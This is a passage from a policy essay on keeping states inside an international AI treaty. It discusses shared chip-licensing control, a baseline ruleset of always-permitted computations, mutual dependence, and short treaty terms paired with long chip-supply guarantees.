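Shared control would give several states a say in each penalty. Aarne and Petrie mention a design in which chips keep running if any one of a group of major states signs their operating licence, so disabling a user's chips requires all of them to agree. This protects members well against abuse. But if China were in the group, it could leave the treaty and go on licensing its own chips. If every state in the group had to sign, either the United States or China could disable the other's chips on its own.

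Under an intermediate rule, in which two of the three members must sign, a state that left could keep using its chips only if one of the other two supported it. The penalty would depend on the remaining two agreeing to impose it. Europe's formal share in control of SWIFT did not protect its position on Iran in 2018, but governments that held the signing keys themselves might be harder to intimidate than a cooperative of banks with business in New York.

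Aarne and Petrie also describe a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of computations that chips would always allow, such as work on small clusters and the running of models already approved as safe. Hospitals and banks could then keep their AI services even if their government left the treaty. A shutdown would be much less frightening and would be directed at what the treaty is meant to prevent. But a state that wanted only ordinary AI services would lose little by leaving. Aarne and Petrie expect this baseline to be technically very difficult in early versions of the hardware.

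### Mutual dependence

If each member needed something that only the others could supply, leaving would hurt even the strongest members. The truce between the United States and China suggests that mutual dependence can keep countries in an agreement, but perhaps only until they have the replacements their governments are funding.

Another problem is that an AI treaty would require the United States to keep supplying a competitor. Clayton and colleagues find that a hub state has more reason to restrict sales to its rival when the two sell similar products to other countries, because better products from the rival give those countries a better alternative to the hub. As Chinese chips and AI services approached American ones in quality, Washington would have more reason to hold back the supplies it had promised. China would also need those supplies less, so both sides would have less interest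 in the exchange.

### Short treaty terms

A treaty could also run for a few years at a time and come up for renewal before its members finish building substitutes. In the example with σ at 3, a five-year treaty would end while the member still gained by staying. Governments may find a temporary limit on AI easier to accept than one with no end date. But a single short term would not be enough for Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, and every renewal would let members leave without penalty.

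Short terms are worse for chip supply, because doubts about future supply give buyers a reason to find other sources, as they did for the German utilities. A member that knew its access might end in five years would have a strong reason to order its first chip factory now.

The treaty could guarantee chip supplies for ten years or more while letting members revise the limits on AI every two or three years. Members could then adjust the limits as they learned more about the risks, without putting their chip supplies in doubt each time. The guarantee would have to end when a member withdrew, because otherwise there would be no penalty for leaving. Each revision would also let members whose own chip industries had grown since the last one ask for higher limits.
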